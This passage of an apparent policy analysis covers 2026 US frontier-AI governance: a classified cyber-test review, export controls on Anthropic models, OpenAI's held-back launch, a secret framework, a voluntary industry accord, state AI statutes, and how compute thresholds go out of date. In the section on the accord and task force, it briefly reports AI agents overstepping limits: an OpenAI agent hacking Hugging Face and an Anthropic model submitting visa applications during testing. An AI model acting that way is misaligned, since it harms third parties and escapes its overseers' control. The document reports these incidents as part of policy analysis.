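| Trigger | More than 10^26 operations of training compute, until the Commerce Secretary set new conditions | A score on a cyber test, at a level the NSA director chooses |
| Dangers in view | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| What developers do | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Give officials access before release, if they choose |
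| Openness | Public threshold, confidential reports | Classified test and threshold, unpublished framework |
| Legal force | Binding, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary, with no statute named |

The new trigger measures danger more directly than training compute does, and better algorithms will not make it obsolete the way they do a compute threshold. The NSA director can also change it without waiting for the president. But it gives much less warning because it relies on testing finished models. A model that was poor at hacking but could help an amateur build a biological weapon might also fall outside it.

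The secrecy also affects durability. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that officials will share the threshold only with AI developers and researchers, "as appropriate". If a future director doubled the required score, most models could drop out of the review while the order stayed in force unchanged, and the public would have no way to notice. Under BIS's proposed regulation, officials would have had to make any change to the 10^26 figure in public.

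Biden's order based its reporting duty on a statute, whereas Trump's rests on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States" in general. An article in Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created a licensing system without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. It predicts that courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried. The voluntary version avoids that problem because it creates no duty to challenge, but officials cannot compel a company that declines.

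On one point Trump's order asks for more than Biden's did, because officials, like CAISI's testers, get to work with the model itself.

### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring export licences for both models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the result a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reports that Americans lost access too. Anthropic probably had little choice, because a company cannot easily sort the users of a public model by nationality. The department lifted the licence requirement within weeks.

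The Center for American Progress calls this a "stark contradiction" of the order's promise not to require licences, and it did go against the spirit of that promise. Legally, though, section 3 provides only that nothing in that section authorises licensing, and the Commerce Department was acting under the export statute.

The department also had a general rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of model weights. It was still on the books in June 2026, but officials were not enforcing it. The rule would not have fitted this case well, because it covered copies of a model's weights and Anthropic was selling access to a model on its own servers. Still, the department was imposing an unpublished control on one company while declining to enforce a published control on a whole class of models.

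### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but did not release it to the public. The company said it had shown the government its plans and, at the government's request, was starting with a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report that the Center for American Progress quotes.

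Accounts differ on how much control officials had over the list of partners. In its statement, OpenAI said only that it told the government which partners were participating. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, says in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) that the government vetted them, and PYMNTS, a business news site, says the government approved them. Either way, no published legal instrument required the delay. The Center for American Progress is "certain" that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is a reasonable inference about motive, though OpenAI may also have wanted to stay on good terms with an administration whose help it needed for other things.

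Critics on the left and the right both called the arrangement licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, argued on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement that the order had set up involuntary licensing under a voluntary label, and that events in June had proved it. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was "concocting" a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything Biden had done.

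"Licensing" is too generous a term for what happened in June, because neither company had a published standard to meet. A licensing system normally has an application, a standard for approval and some route of appeal, and developers can plan around those. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, more accurately described it as an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* likewise describes case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

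The licensing description also fits the later months less well than June. By early September OpenAI had released Astra, its first model to reach the highest level of cybersecurity risk on the company's own scale. The release led to calls for public reporting of AI incidents, which suggests that critics by then saw too little government control of releases rather than too much.

### A framework that few people have read

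On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by the deadline, and an official confirmed this to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not publish the text or say when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials showed the final version to a wider group that included Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026).

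The public knows the framework's contents through people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a report on the meeting of 4 August, says the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and only if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with restricted access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, with no single office in charge. They also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, which lets testers see what users will get but leaves less time to fix any problems they find.

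The order's trigger is a score on a cyber test, but the companies saw a verbal description that is narrower in excluding open models and broader in covering national security risks in general. The classified threshold may still decide which models are covered. A source in Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) said that the government was in effect relying on companies to know when they were making a new frontier model.

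The companies cannot easily check what they agreed to, either. Officials did not let attendees at the August meeting photograph or scan the document, and a month later the companies were working largely from memory. If a later version differed, a company would struggle to prove it.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and said the country could not regulate such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only tech companies know what is in it (post reproduced in Fortune, 2026). Semafor reported that firms that had not seen the framework might not join a review they knew little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) noted that the administration had largely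 left open-source developers out of the preview.

The White House replied that unclassified material need not be broadcast to everyone. There is good reason to keep the cyber test itself secret, since publishing it would tell attackers what to look for and let developers train models to score below the threshold. That reason does not apply to procedures such as how long officials keep a model, who may see it and how a company can object. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether developers may also share them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent sources.

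It is also hard to say which companies have joined. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was pressing Meta in late June to submit its models, when OpenAI, Google and others were already submitting theirs. Meta attended the August meeting, but attending a briefing does not commit a company to a review.

### The accord and the task force

By September the government had shifted its attention from how models could help hackers to what models did on their own. An OpenAI agent had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The August framework had no process for reporting such incidents to the public.

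On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The six companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems, outside evaluation, and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that the accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for firmer rules.

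Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its first "action" followed an incident in which an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, 2026). By mid-October the task force had told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

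In early December the White House published dates for the accord. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards for those controls are due, and the companies aim to hold a first board review. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that no date binds the auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

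### How much changed under one president

The usual worry about executive orders is that the next president will revoke them. In 2026 the government's terms for AI developers changed repeatedly with no change of president:

| Date | What happened | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Trump pulls the draft with a 90-day review | Looser |
| 2 June | He signs an order with a voluntary 30-day review | Tighter than no review |
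| 12 June | Commerce requires licences for two Anthropic models, then lifts the control within weeks | Much tighter, then looser |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits its launch at the government's request | Tighter |
| 8 July | The administration clears a broad launch | Looser |
| 1 August | Officials finish a framework that leaves out open models | Mixed |
| 29 September | Six companies agree to police themselves | A promise without enforcement |
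| October | The task force tells companies to report incidents | Tighter |
| December | The White House publishes dates for the companies' promises | Slightly tighter |

Trump did not revoke Executive Order 14409 during this period, so the method used in the studies on revocation would count it as one order, still in force. Those studies therefore miss much of the instability that matters to a company deciding whether to launch a model next month, or to anyone relying on the government to check the model first.

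Executive discretion does not always favour the industry. Trump had campaigned against AI regulation, but in June 2026 his officials restricted a released model in a way that Biden's order gave nobody the power to do. They used the same export statute that had let BIS loosen its policy on selling chips to China in January. Executive discretion, which supporters of strict AI rules sometimes blame for letting safeguards lapse, allowed the AI Diffusion Rule to go unenforced but also allowed the fastest intervention in a model release so far.

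A company cannot predict how the executive branch will use that power, or why. The Pentagon had been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February, and the administration was trying in court to designate the company a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress argues that this history leaves little reason to trust the administration's motives, but accepts that the control on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether security or a grudge motivated a control, which also harms the government when the control is justified.

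### The case for acting without a new law

The administration's defenders can point to its speed. Mythos appeared in April, and the order followed by early June. The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable 5 became public. By comparison, BIS took more than ten months to propose Biden's reporting rule, which would not have let officials delay a release. Congress has still not passed a law on the release of frontier models. Even the Center for American Progress, which opposes the administration's response, accepts that Mythos's hacking abilities posed a new risk.

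Speed also limited the harm from mistakes. If the control on Fable was an overreaction, it cost Anthropic a few weeks of sales, whereas a statutory ban might have lasted years after the facts changed.

The fast response depended on a statute, which weakens part of this defence. The order had produced no framework by 12 June and would not produce one for another seven weeks. The response relied instead on the Commerce Department's standing power under the Export Control Reform Act. The June episode is therefore better evidence for having a law that lets officials act quickly than for doing without one.

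Khan criticized the administration for dismissing the risks and so failing to prepare or to hire the experts it needed, and this criticism is also hard to answer. The reports that Biden's order required might have given officials some warning before April, but they might also have added little, since CAISI was already testing unreleased models.

The response also relied on Anthropic. The company announced what Mythos could do and voluntarily held the model back, which gave the government two months to write an order. Officials would have had less time if a developer had said nothing or misjudged its model. If a developer had published the model's weights, officials would have had nothing to restrict, because a letter from the Commerce Department cannot recall files people have already downloaded.

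## Have AI rules made by legislatures been more stable?

The executive branch changed its terms for AI developers several times in 2026 under the same president. A statute should be steadier, because a legislature has to vote to change it. Research on American laws and agencies supports this only in part, and the record of AI statutes is mixed. Three states have put the threshold from Biden's revoked order into law, but legislators in Colorado and the European Union postponed major duties before any company had to meet them.

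### How often Congress undoes its own laws

Congress rarely repeals a law outright. Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, summarises a study in which he and Nate Birkhead classified every bill introduced in Congress over 60 years as a new law, an amendment, a reauthorisation, a spending bill or a repeal. Repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber, even after allowing for other differences between the bills. Part of Ragusa's explanation is that sponsors of a new law can adjust it until enough members agree, while a repeal offers only the policy that applied before. A law also creates beneficiaries who lobby to keep it, and the party that passed it will defend it to protect its reputation.

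The risk of repeal is highest in a law's first ten years and then falls sharply, and every AI statute is still in its first ten years. Ragusa found that one party's control of the whole government predicts repeals only weakly. Whether the majority is united and has just returned from a long time in the minority matters more. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) links the spikes in major repeals between 1877 and 2012 to the same two conditions.

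But Congress can also undo a law by amending it, cutting its funding or failing to renew it. In 2017 Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 law on health insurance, but they cut its penalty for going uninsured to zero. Ragusa thought the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidises clean energy, had a good chance of surviving the Congress elected in 2024. That Congress has not repealed the act, but in July 2025 it ended or shortened many of the act's tax credits. Both laws would be classed as survivors in a study that counted only repeals.

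Congress or the courts removed or cut back several of the most consequential provisions of the Affordable Care Act, some before they took effect (Scheffler 2024). For example, Congress twice postponed a tax on expensive employer health plans and then repealed it in 2019, before anyone had paid it. Scheffler attributes the losses partly to trade-offs between getting the law enacted and making it hard to undo. A distant start date probably involves such a trade-off, since it makes a provision easier to vote for but gives opponents years to remove it.

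Federal programmes are also less permanent than their reputation suggests. In *After Enactment*, Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) followed every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003 and found that it was common for programmes to die and for Congress to merge or restructure them. Programmes were most at risk when the partisan make-up of the sitting Congress differed greatly from that of the Congress that had created them. A change of party therefore threatens statutory programmes as well as executive orders, but for statutory programmes the change has to happen in Congress.

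How Congress passes a law also affects how long it stays unchanged. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than those written by strong, unified ones. The report on their follow-up project, on the grants database Grantome, adds that laws passed under divided government are amended sooner. Thrower's theory predicts the opposite for executive orders. These findings also cast some doubt on the common view that a bipartisan AI law would be the most stable kind, although an amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it.

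The best evidence that legislating makes a lasting difference comes from referendums. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *How long do policy changes matter?*, tracked more than 800 state policies that voters narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. A measure that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5%, so later differences between the two groups should come mostly from passage itself. A hundred years later, just under 80% of the narrow winners were in force, while just under 40% of the narrow losers had since passed and were in force too.

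AI laws may be less durable than this. The same study found that policies were less persistent if they kept attracting interest after the vote and, on weaker evidence, if politicians could adjust them by degrees, as with taxes. AI attracts a great deal of interest, and a compute threshold or a start date is easy to adjust. In Congress, failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form. The same happened in California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed a milder one a year later.

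### Do agencies founded by statute outlive the others?

Unlike those studies, *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) compares statutes with executive action in the same data. It uses survival analysis to estimate the yearly risk of termination for 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997 the government had terminated 251 of them, or 59% (the article gives 62%).

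An agency created by statute had about half the risk of one created by executive action. The risk rose by about two thirds when the president was from a different party than the president in office at the agency's founding, and it roughly doubled under unified government.

The risk was highest when one party took complete control from the other. Lewis's model includes numbers for a new House majority, an opposing president, unified government and the combination of all three. Adding them gives

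e^(−0.14 + 0.41 + 0.56 + 0.75) = e^1.58 ≈ 4.9,

so the risk is almost five times as high. Lewis reports a smaller increase of 236%, apparently because he added the separate percentages when the model requires multiplying them. Creation by statute contributes −0.68, which brings the result down to

e^(1.58 − 0.68) = e^0.90 ≈ 2.5.

A statutory agency facing a complete change of control therefore has about two and a half times the risk of an agency created by executive action that faces none of these conditions. On these estimates, a statute lowers the risk, but not by enough to offset a complete loss of power by the people who passed it.

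Even the halved risk may overstate the effect of the statute itself. Congress is more likely to write an agency into law if the agency has broad support, and such an agency would probably last longer anyway. Agency design also matters. In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) found that agencies insulated from presidential control lasted longer than others.

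An agency that survives in these data may still have changed what it does. Lewis did not count an agency as terminated if it only changed its name or moved intact into a larger agency, so the former US AI Safety Institute would probably count as a survivor despite two new names and a change of priorities.

The share of Lewis's agencies that survived to the end of 1997 (41%) is not comparable to the share of executive orders that presidents have never revoked (74%), because the second figure includes orders that no longer have any effect.

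### The number that outlived the order

Newsom signed the milder California bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. It also specifies that fine-tuning counts toward the total, which the order had left unclear.

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency services office about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law protects employees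 who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature amended it in March 2026, but Hochul had agreed to the changes before she signed, so the amendment was mostly not a sign of instability. New York governors often sign a bill after legislators promise to amend it. The changes brought the law closer to California's. The New York law's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

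Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law imposes a duty to publish and also requires audits from 2028.

New York and Illinois also use the threshold of 10^26 operations. It was only an interim condition in Biden's order, and the federal government has since dropped it from its own rules. Three state statutes now include it, and none of them depends on the Defense Production Act or a president's approval.

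The spread of the number is only weak evidence that it is the right one. States had practical reasons to copy it, since developers already knew how to count towards it and a shared figure spares them three different calculations. The duties attached to it have changed much more. Biden's order relied on confidential reports of training plans, which were meant to give advance warning. The state laws rely mainly on publication and on reports after something has gone wrong, so most of that warning has been lost.

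Local politics may explain the stability of these laws just as well as their legal form does. Democrats held the governorship and both legislative chambers in all three states when the laws passed. Maltzman and Shipan's findings suggest that laws made by a unified coalition last longer, though they studied Congress, not state legislatures. These laws have also not yet faced a later government that opposes them.

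### Colorado's law and Europe's postponed duties

One party's control of a legislature does not guarantee stable AI rules. Colorado's Democratic legislature passed the country's broadest state AI law in May 2024. The law would have required companies to take reasonable care that AI used in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing did not discriminate unlawfully. These duties were due to begin on 1 February 2026, but in an August 2025 special session the legislature postponed them to 30 June 2026.

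Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court in April 2026, before the new date arrived. By July the legislature had repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189, which covers automated decision-making technology and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended because of the xAI case, although the attorney general was still preparing detailed rules and had scheduled a hearing on them for 26 October. More than two and a half years after Colorado passed its first AI law, no company has had to comply with either version.

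The European Union kept its statute, the AI Act, but delayed some of its requirements. Duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or built into medical devices, were due to start on 2 August 2026 for some systems and a year later for others. An amendment moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline.

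The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. The change needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments and took about eight months, which is fast for a statute of this size.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, the part of the same Act that most closely resembles Biden's order, began on schedule on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

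One reason for the difference may be the number of companies involved. Few companies build the largest general-purpose models, while the high-risk duties cover many ordinary businesses, as did Colorado's law. A legislature that regulates every employer using a hiring tool will hear from far more people before the start date. But the missing standards would explain the European delay equally well, and Colorado's legislators had their own doubts about whether their law was workable.

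### Can a president undo a state law by order?

In December 2025 Trump signed the executive order that discourages state regulation of AI. In it, he directed the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them.

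The order could not repeal any of those laws. Under the Constitution, state law can be overridden by the Constitution itself, treaties, acts of Congress and regulations issued under those acts, but not by a president's instructions to his own officials. Congress has passed no law that displaces state rules on frontier models, although members have introduced bills to do so, and Trump's order asked his advisers to recommend one. Until Congress acts, the administration has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or other existing federal law.

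The task force can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, but in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California pig-welfare law that mostly burdened farmers outside the state. It can also argue that a state law conflicts with a federal statute, but few federal statutes concern frontier models.

Free speech is a more serious problem for laws that make companies publish information. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate content. A developer could make a similar argument against the safety frameworks in SB 53. California could answer that a description of safety tests is factual information about a product, unlike an opinion about which posts count as hate speech. California's argument seems stronger, but a court could disagree.

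Even without a federal victory, the threat of a lawsuit and the loss of federal money may lead a state to weaken its law or decide not to pass one. That effect is hard to measure, and Colorado is not a clean example because its legislature first postponed the 2024 law four months before Trump signed the order. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, describes a federal proposal that still singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination" after the state had repealed it.

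The December order is as easy to revoke as Biden's was, and a later president could disband the task force on his first day. But any court ruling the task force had won would remain. So although the order cannot itself undo a state law, it could have effects that last much longer than the order.

### The results in court so far

xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which alters pictures to show people naked, five days before it took effect. The legislature had set penalties of $500,000 per violation, and ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) reports that no other state had such a law. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, arguing that the ban restricted speech in violation of the First Amendment. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed in support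 of the company in August.

The judge refused to block the law, first on 31 July and again on 4 September. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on a site that tracks such cases, the judge ruled against xAI in September mainly because the company had waited about three months after the law passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state. xAI appealed the September ruling the same day.

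This was a defeat for xAI and the Justice Department, but it is only modest evidence that state AI laws are safe from legal challenge. The ruling was based largely on timing, so a company that sued promptly could do better. Protecting people from fake nude pictures of themselves is also an unusually sympathetic purpose. In Colorado, by contrast, enforcement was suspended after xAI sued, which spared companies the law's duties without a judge having to find it unconstitutional. Neither case concerns a law on frontier models.

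### Do statutes last, or only change more slowly?

The AI statutes have fared as follows:

| Law | Original start of duties | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Started on time |
| Colorado, 2024 Act | 1 February 2026 | Postponed to 30 June 2026, then repealed |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Enforcement suspended as of October 2026 |
| Minnesota, nudification ban | 1 August 2026 | Started on time, and a judge refused to block it |
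| EU, powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Started on time |
| EU, duties for high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 | Postponed by 16 and 12 months |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Not yet due |

The table omits New York because its legislature settled the start date through the agreed amendment. Connecticut's CART Act could be counted among the laws that have begun to apply. Mills notes that since 1 October 2026 the act has required employers to say in their official layoff notices whether the layoffs involved AI.

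In every case of retreat, legislators changed the law before its duties applied, as happened with parts of the Affordable Care Act. Before a duty starts, companies know what it will cost them, but nobody can yet point to a benefit. After it starts, companies have already paid for much of the compliance work, and the published reports have readers who would notice if the reports stopped. Laws that have begun to apply may look more durable for this reason, or because legislatures give early start dates to the duties that companies mind least. The oldest frontier-model statute in force, California's, has applied for only 11 months.

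Statutes have therefore not been reliably durable, but they have changed more slowly and in public. Colorado's legislature took two years and at least two votes to abandon a law that Trump could have revoked in a day had it been an executive order. Anyone could read the new dates in Colorado and Brussels, and opponents could lobby against them. The public can do neither with the federal threshold for reviewing frontier models, because it is classified.

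Slow change can still discourage compliance. The Grantome report argues that companies will not invest in complying with a law they expect the legislature to repeal or revise. A Colorado employer that prepared for the February 2026 deadline spent money on duties that never took effect, while one that ignored the law lost nothing. Each postponement gives companies more reason to wait the next time.

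A statute does not guarantee enforcement either, as the Corporate Transparency Act showed. A state attorney general who disliked SB 53 could decline to bring cases. Companies would still have a legal duty to publish their frameworks, and outsiders could see who had stopped. That is better protection than Biden's reporting requirement had, because those reports were confidential.

On this evidence, an AI rule is more likely to last if it takes effect early and applies to few companies. Illinois's audit requirement applies to few companies but does not take effect early. The legislature will meet in 2027, before any audit is due, so companies that dislike the requirement will have the whole session to argue for a delay.

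## Can a law keep a compute threshold up to date?

The frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois all use a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, the figure in Biden's October 2023 order. A fixed number like this goes out of date in two ways. Developers use more computing power every year, so the law comes to cover more models than legislators had in mind, including ones that are no longer unusual. Developers also learn to get more out of each operation, so a new model below the threshold can be as capable as an older one above it, and the law misses models that legislators would have wanted to cover.

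### How many models have crossed 10^26?

No model crossed the threshold for more than a year. By April 2025, two public models had crossed it and about 30 had crossed Europe's threshold of 10^25, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecast written during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

A mid-2025 list by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, includes 33 models at or above 10^25. Only two have estimates above 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch calls the Claude figure speculative and gives a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so the model may be below 10^26. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, so the April count of two must have included another model, most likely OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which Epoch later listed at 6.4 × 10^25.

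Outsiders are this unsure because developers often keep their training compute secret. Epoch then estimates it from a model's benchmark scores, and when it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Developers know their own totals, so a company can apply a compute threshold to itself much more easily than the public can check the result.

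The number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations has almost certainly grown since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though that spending covers running models as well as training them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148. Interpolating between two models in April 2025 and 81 at the end of 2028 at a constant growth rate gives an estimate of about ten now. Epoch AI projects more than 200 by 2030 and warns that the threshold could then become difficult to operate. The count above a lower threshold has grown in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Tracking Large-Scale AI Models* counted 11 models above 10^23 operations in 2020 and 81 by 2024.

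The laws put duties on developers, so counting models overstates the problem. The 33 models on Epoch's 2025 list came from only 12 developers, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made 19 of them. Developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less also have fewer duties under California's law. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a developer that crosses 10^26 does not have to write a safety framework, and its report on each new model only has to cover basics such as the release date, languages and intended uses. If 10^26 became an ordinary amount of compute, the law would cause some pointless paperwork, but it would not overwhelm small companies.

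### How quickly can models below the line catch up?

Efficiency gains are harder to see. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, better optimisation and new model designs among the ways to make a model more capable without more training compute. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for training compute adjusted for such improvements.

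In Epoch's test of its own method, the Chinese model DeepSeek-v2 matched the benchmark scores Epoch expected from a model trained with 4.6 × 10^24 operations, though it took only about 10^24 to train. Some of that gap is ordinary estimation error, and some probably comes from DeepSeek's engineers using their compute well.

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. An ability that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take, three years later,

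10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 10^26 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24.

A developer could now build such a model with less than 4% of the compute that triggers the state laws, which is also below Europe's threshold. The threefold yearly fall in required compute is an assumption, but the result for the American laws does not depend much on it. If the requirement only halved each year, the same ability would take 1.25 × 10^25 operations today, and if it fell fivefold each year, 8 × 10^23. Both are far below the state laws' threshold of 10^26.

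One can object that this doesn't matter, since a model as good as the best of 2023 is no longer frightening. That is a fair point about this particular ability. Nobody had shown that danger began at 10^26, and BIS defended the figure partly on the ground that almost no existing model exceeded it. The more useful calculation starts from a danger that appears later. Suppose the first model that can do serious harm takes 10^27 operations. Under the same assumption, the compute needed for that harm falls to 10^26 after

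ln(10) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 2.1 years.

For about two years, anyone who builds a model with the dangerous ability must exceed the compute threshold. After that, developers can build one below the threshold without triggering any duties to the government or the public. Raising the threshold tenfold would eliminate that 2.1-year period of coverage.

Whether two years is enough depends on the danger. Other developers follow the leaders quickly. Epoch reported in October 2026 that models with openly published weights trailed closed ones in hacking ability by six to seven months. (That finding is about time, not compute, so some of the trailing models may well be above 10^26.) If defenders use the delay to repair their software, a cheap model with last year's hacking skills does less damage. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can patch the human body the way they patch software.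 A later, cheaper model that helps an amateur make a pathogen would be about as dangerous as the first one that could.

### Up or down?

These two kinds of ageing call for opposite corrections. Legislators worried that too many models cross the threshold will want to raise it, while those worried about capable models trained with little compute will want to lower it. To keep covering the ability in the example, California would have to cut its threshold to 3.7 × 10^24, which would bring in every model on Epoch's 2025 list and many weaker ones that nobody regards as a threat.

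A single compute threshold cannot both track the few most advanced models at any given time and cover every model that reaches a fixed level of danger, whoever builds it and however little it costs. A legislature therefore has to choose which of these its threshold is for. American legislatures mostly make this choice indirectly, through update clauses in bills and laws that specify who may change the number and in which direction.

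The simplest law sets a compute threshold and provides no way to revise it. If models with the ability come to need less compute than the threshold, as in the worked example, or if ordinary models come to exceed it, the problem lasts until the legislature amends the law. This arrangement is the most durable and the least flexible. Its main merit is that no official can quietly make the law ineffective by changing the threshold.

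### An official who can only advise

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, part of California's SB 53, requires the state's Department of Technology to make "recommendations about whether and how to update" the law's main definitions. The first are due by 1 January 2027, and new ones are due every year after that. The legislature does not have to adopt them.

The department's instructions are to advise on the definition of a frontier model "so that it applies to foundation models at the frontier". The cheap model of 2026 in the worked example is far behind the frontier, so the department would probably recommend a higher threshold, which would exclude that model. The legislators knew about this gap and wrote in the bill's findings that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

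The department must also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on all three, while a test of what a finished model can do would fail at least the first. The department will therefore probably recommend keeping compute as the measure and changing only the threshold. It must also align its advice with any federal definition, as far as that fits the purposes of the California law. If a federal agency raised its own threshold, California's officials would have a reason to recommend the same.

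The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required an agency to update the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could have lowered or raised the compute threshold without a vote in the legislature. SB 53 keeps the yearly schedule but doesn't give an agency the power to change the definition.

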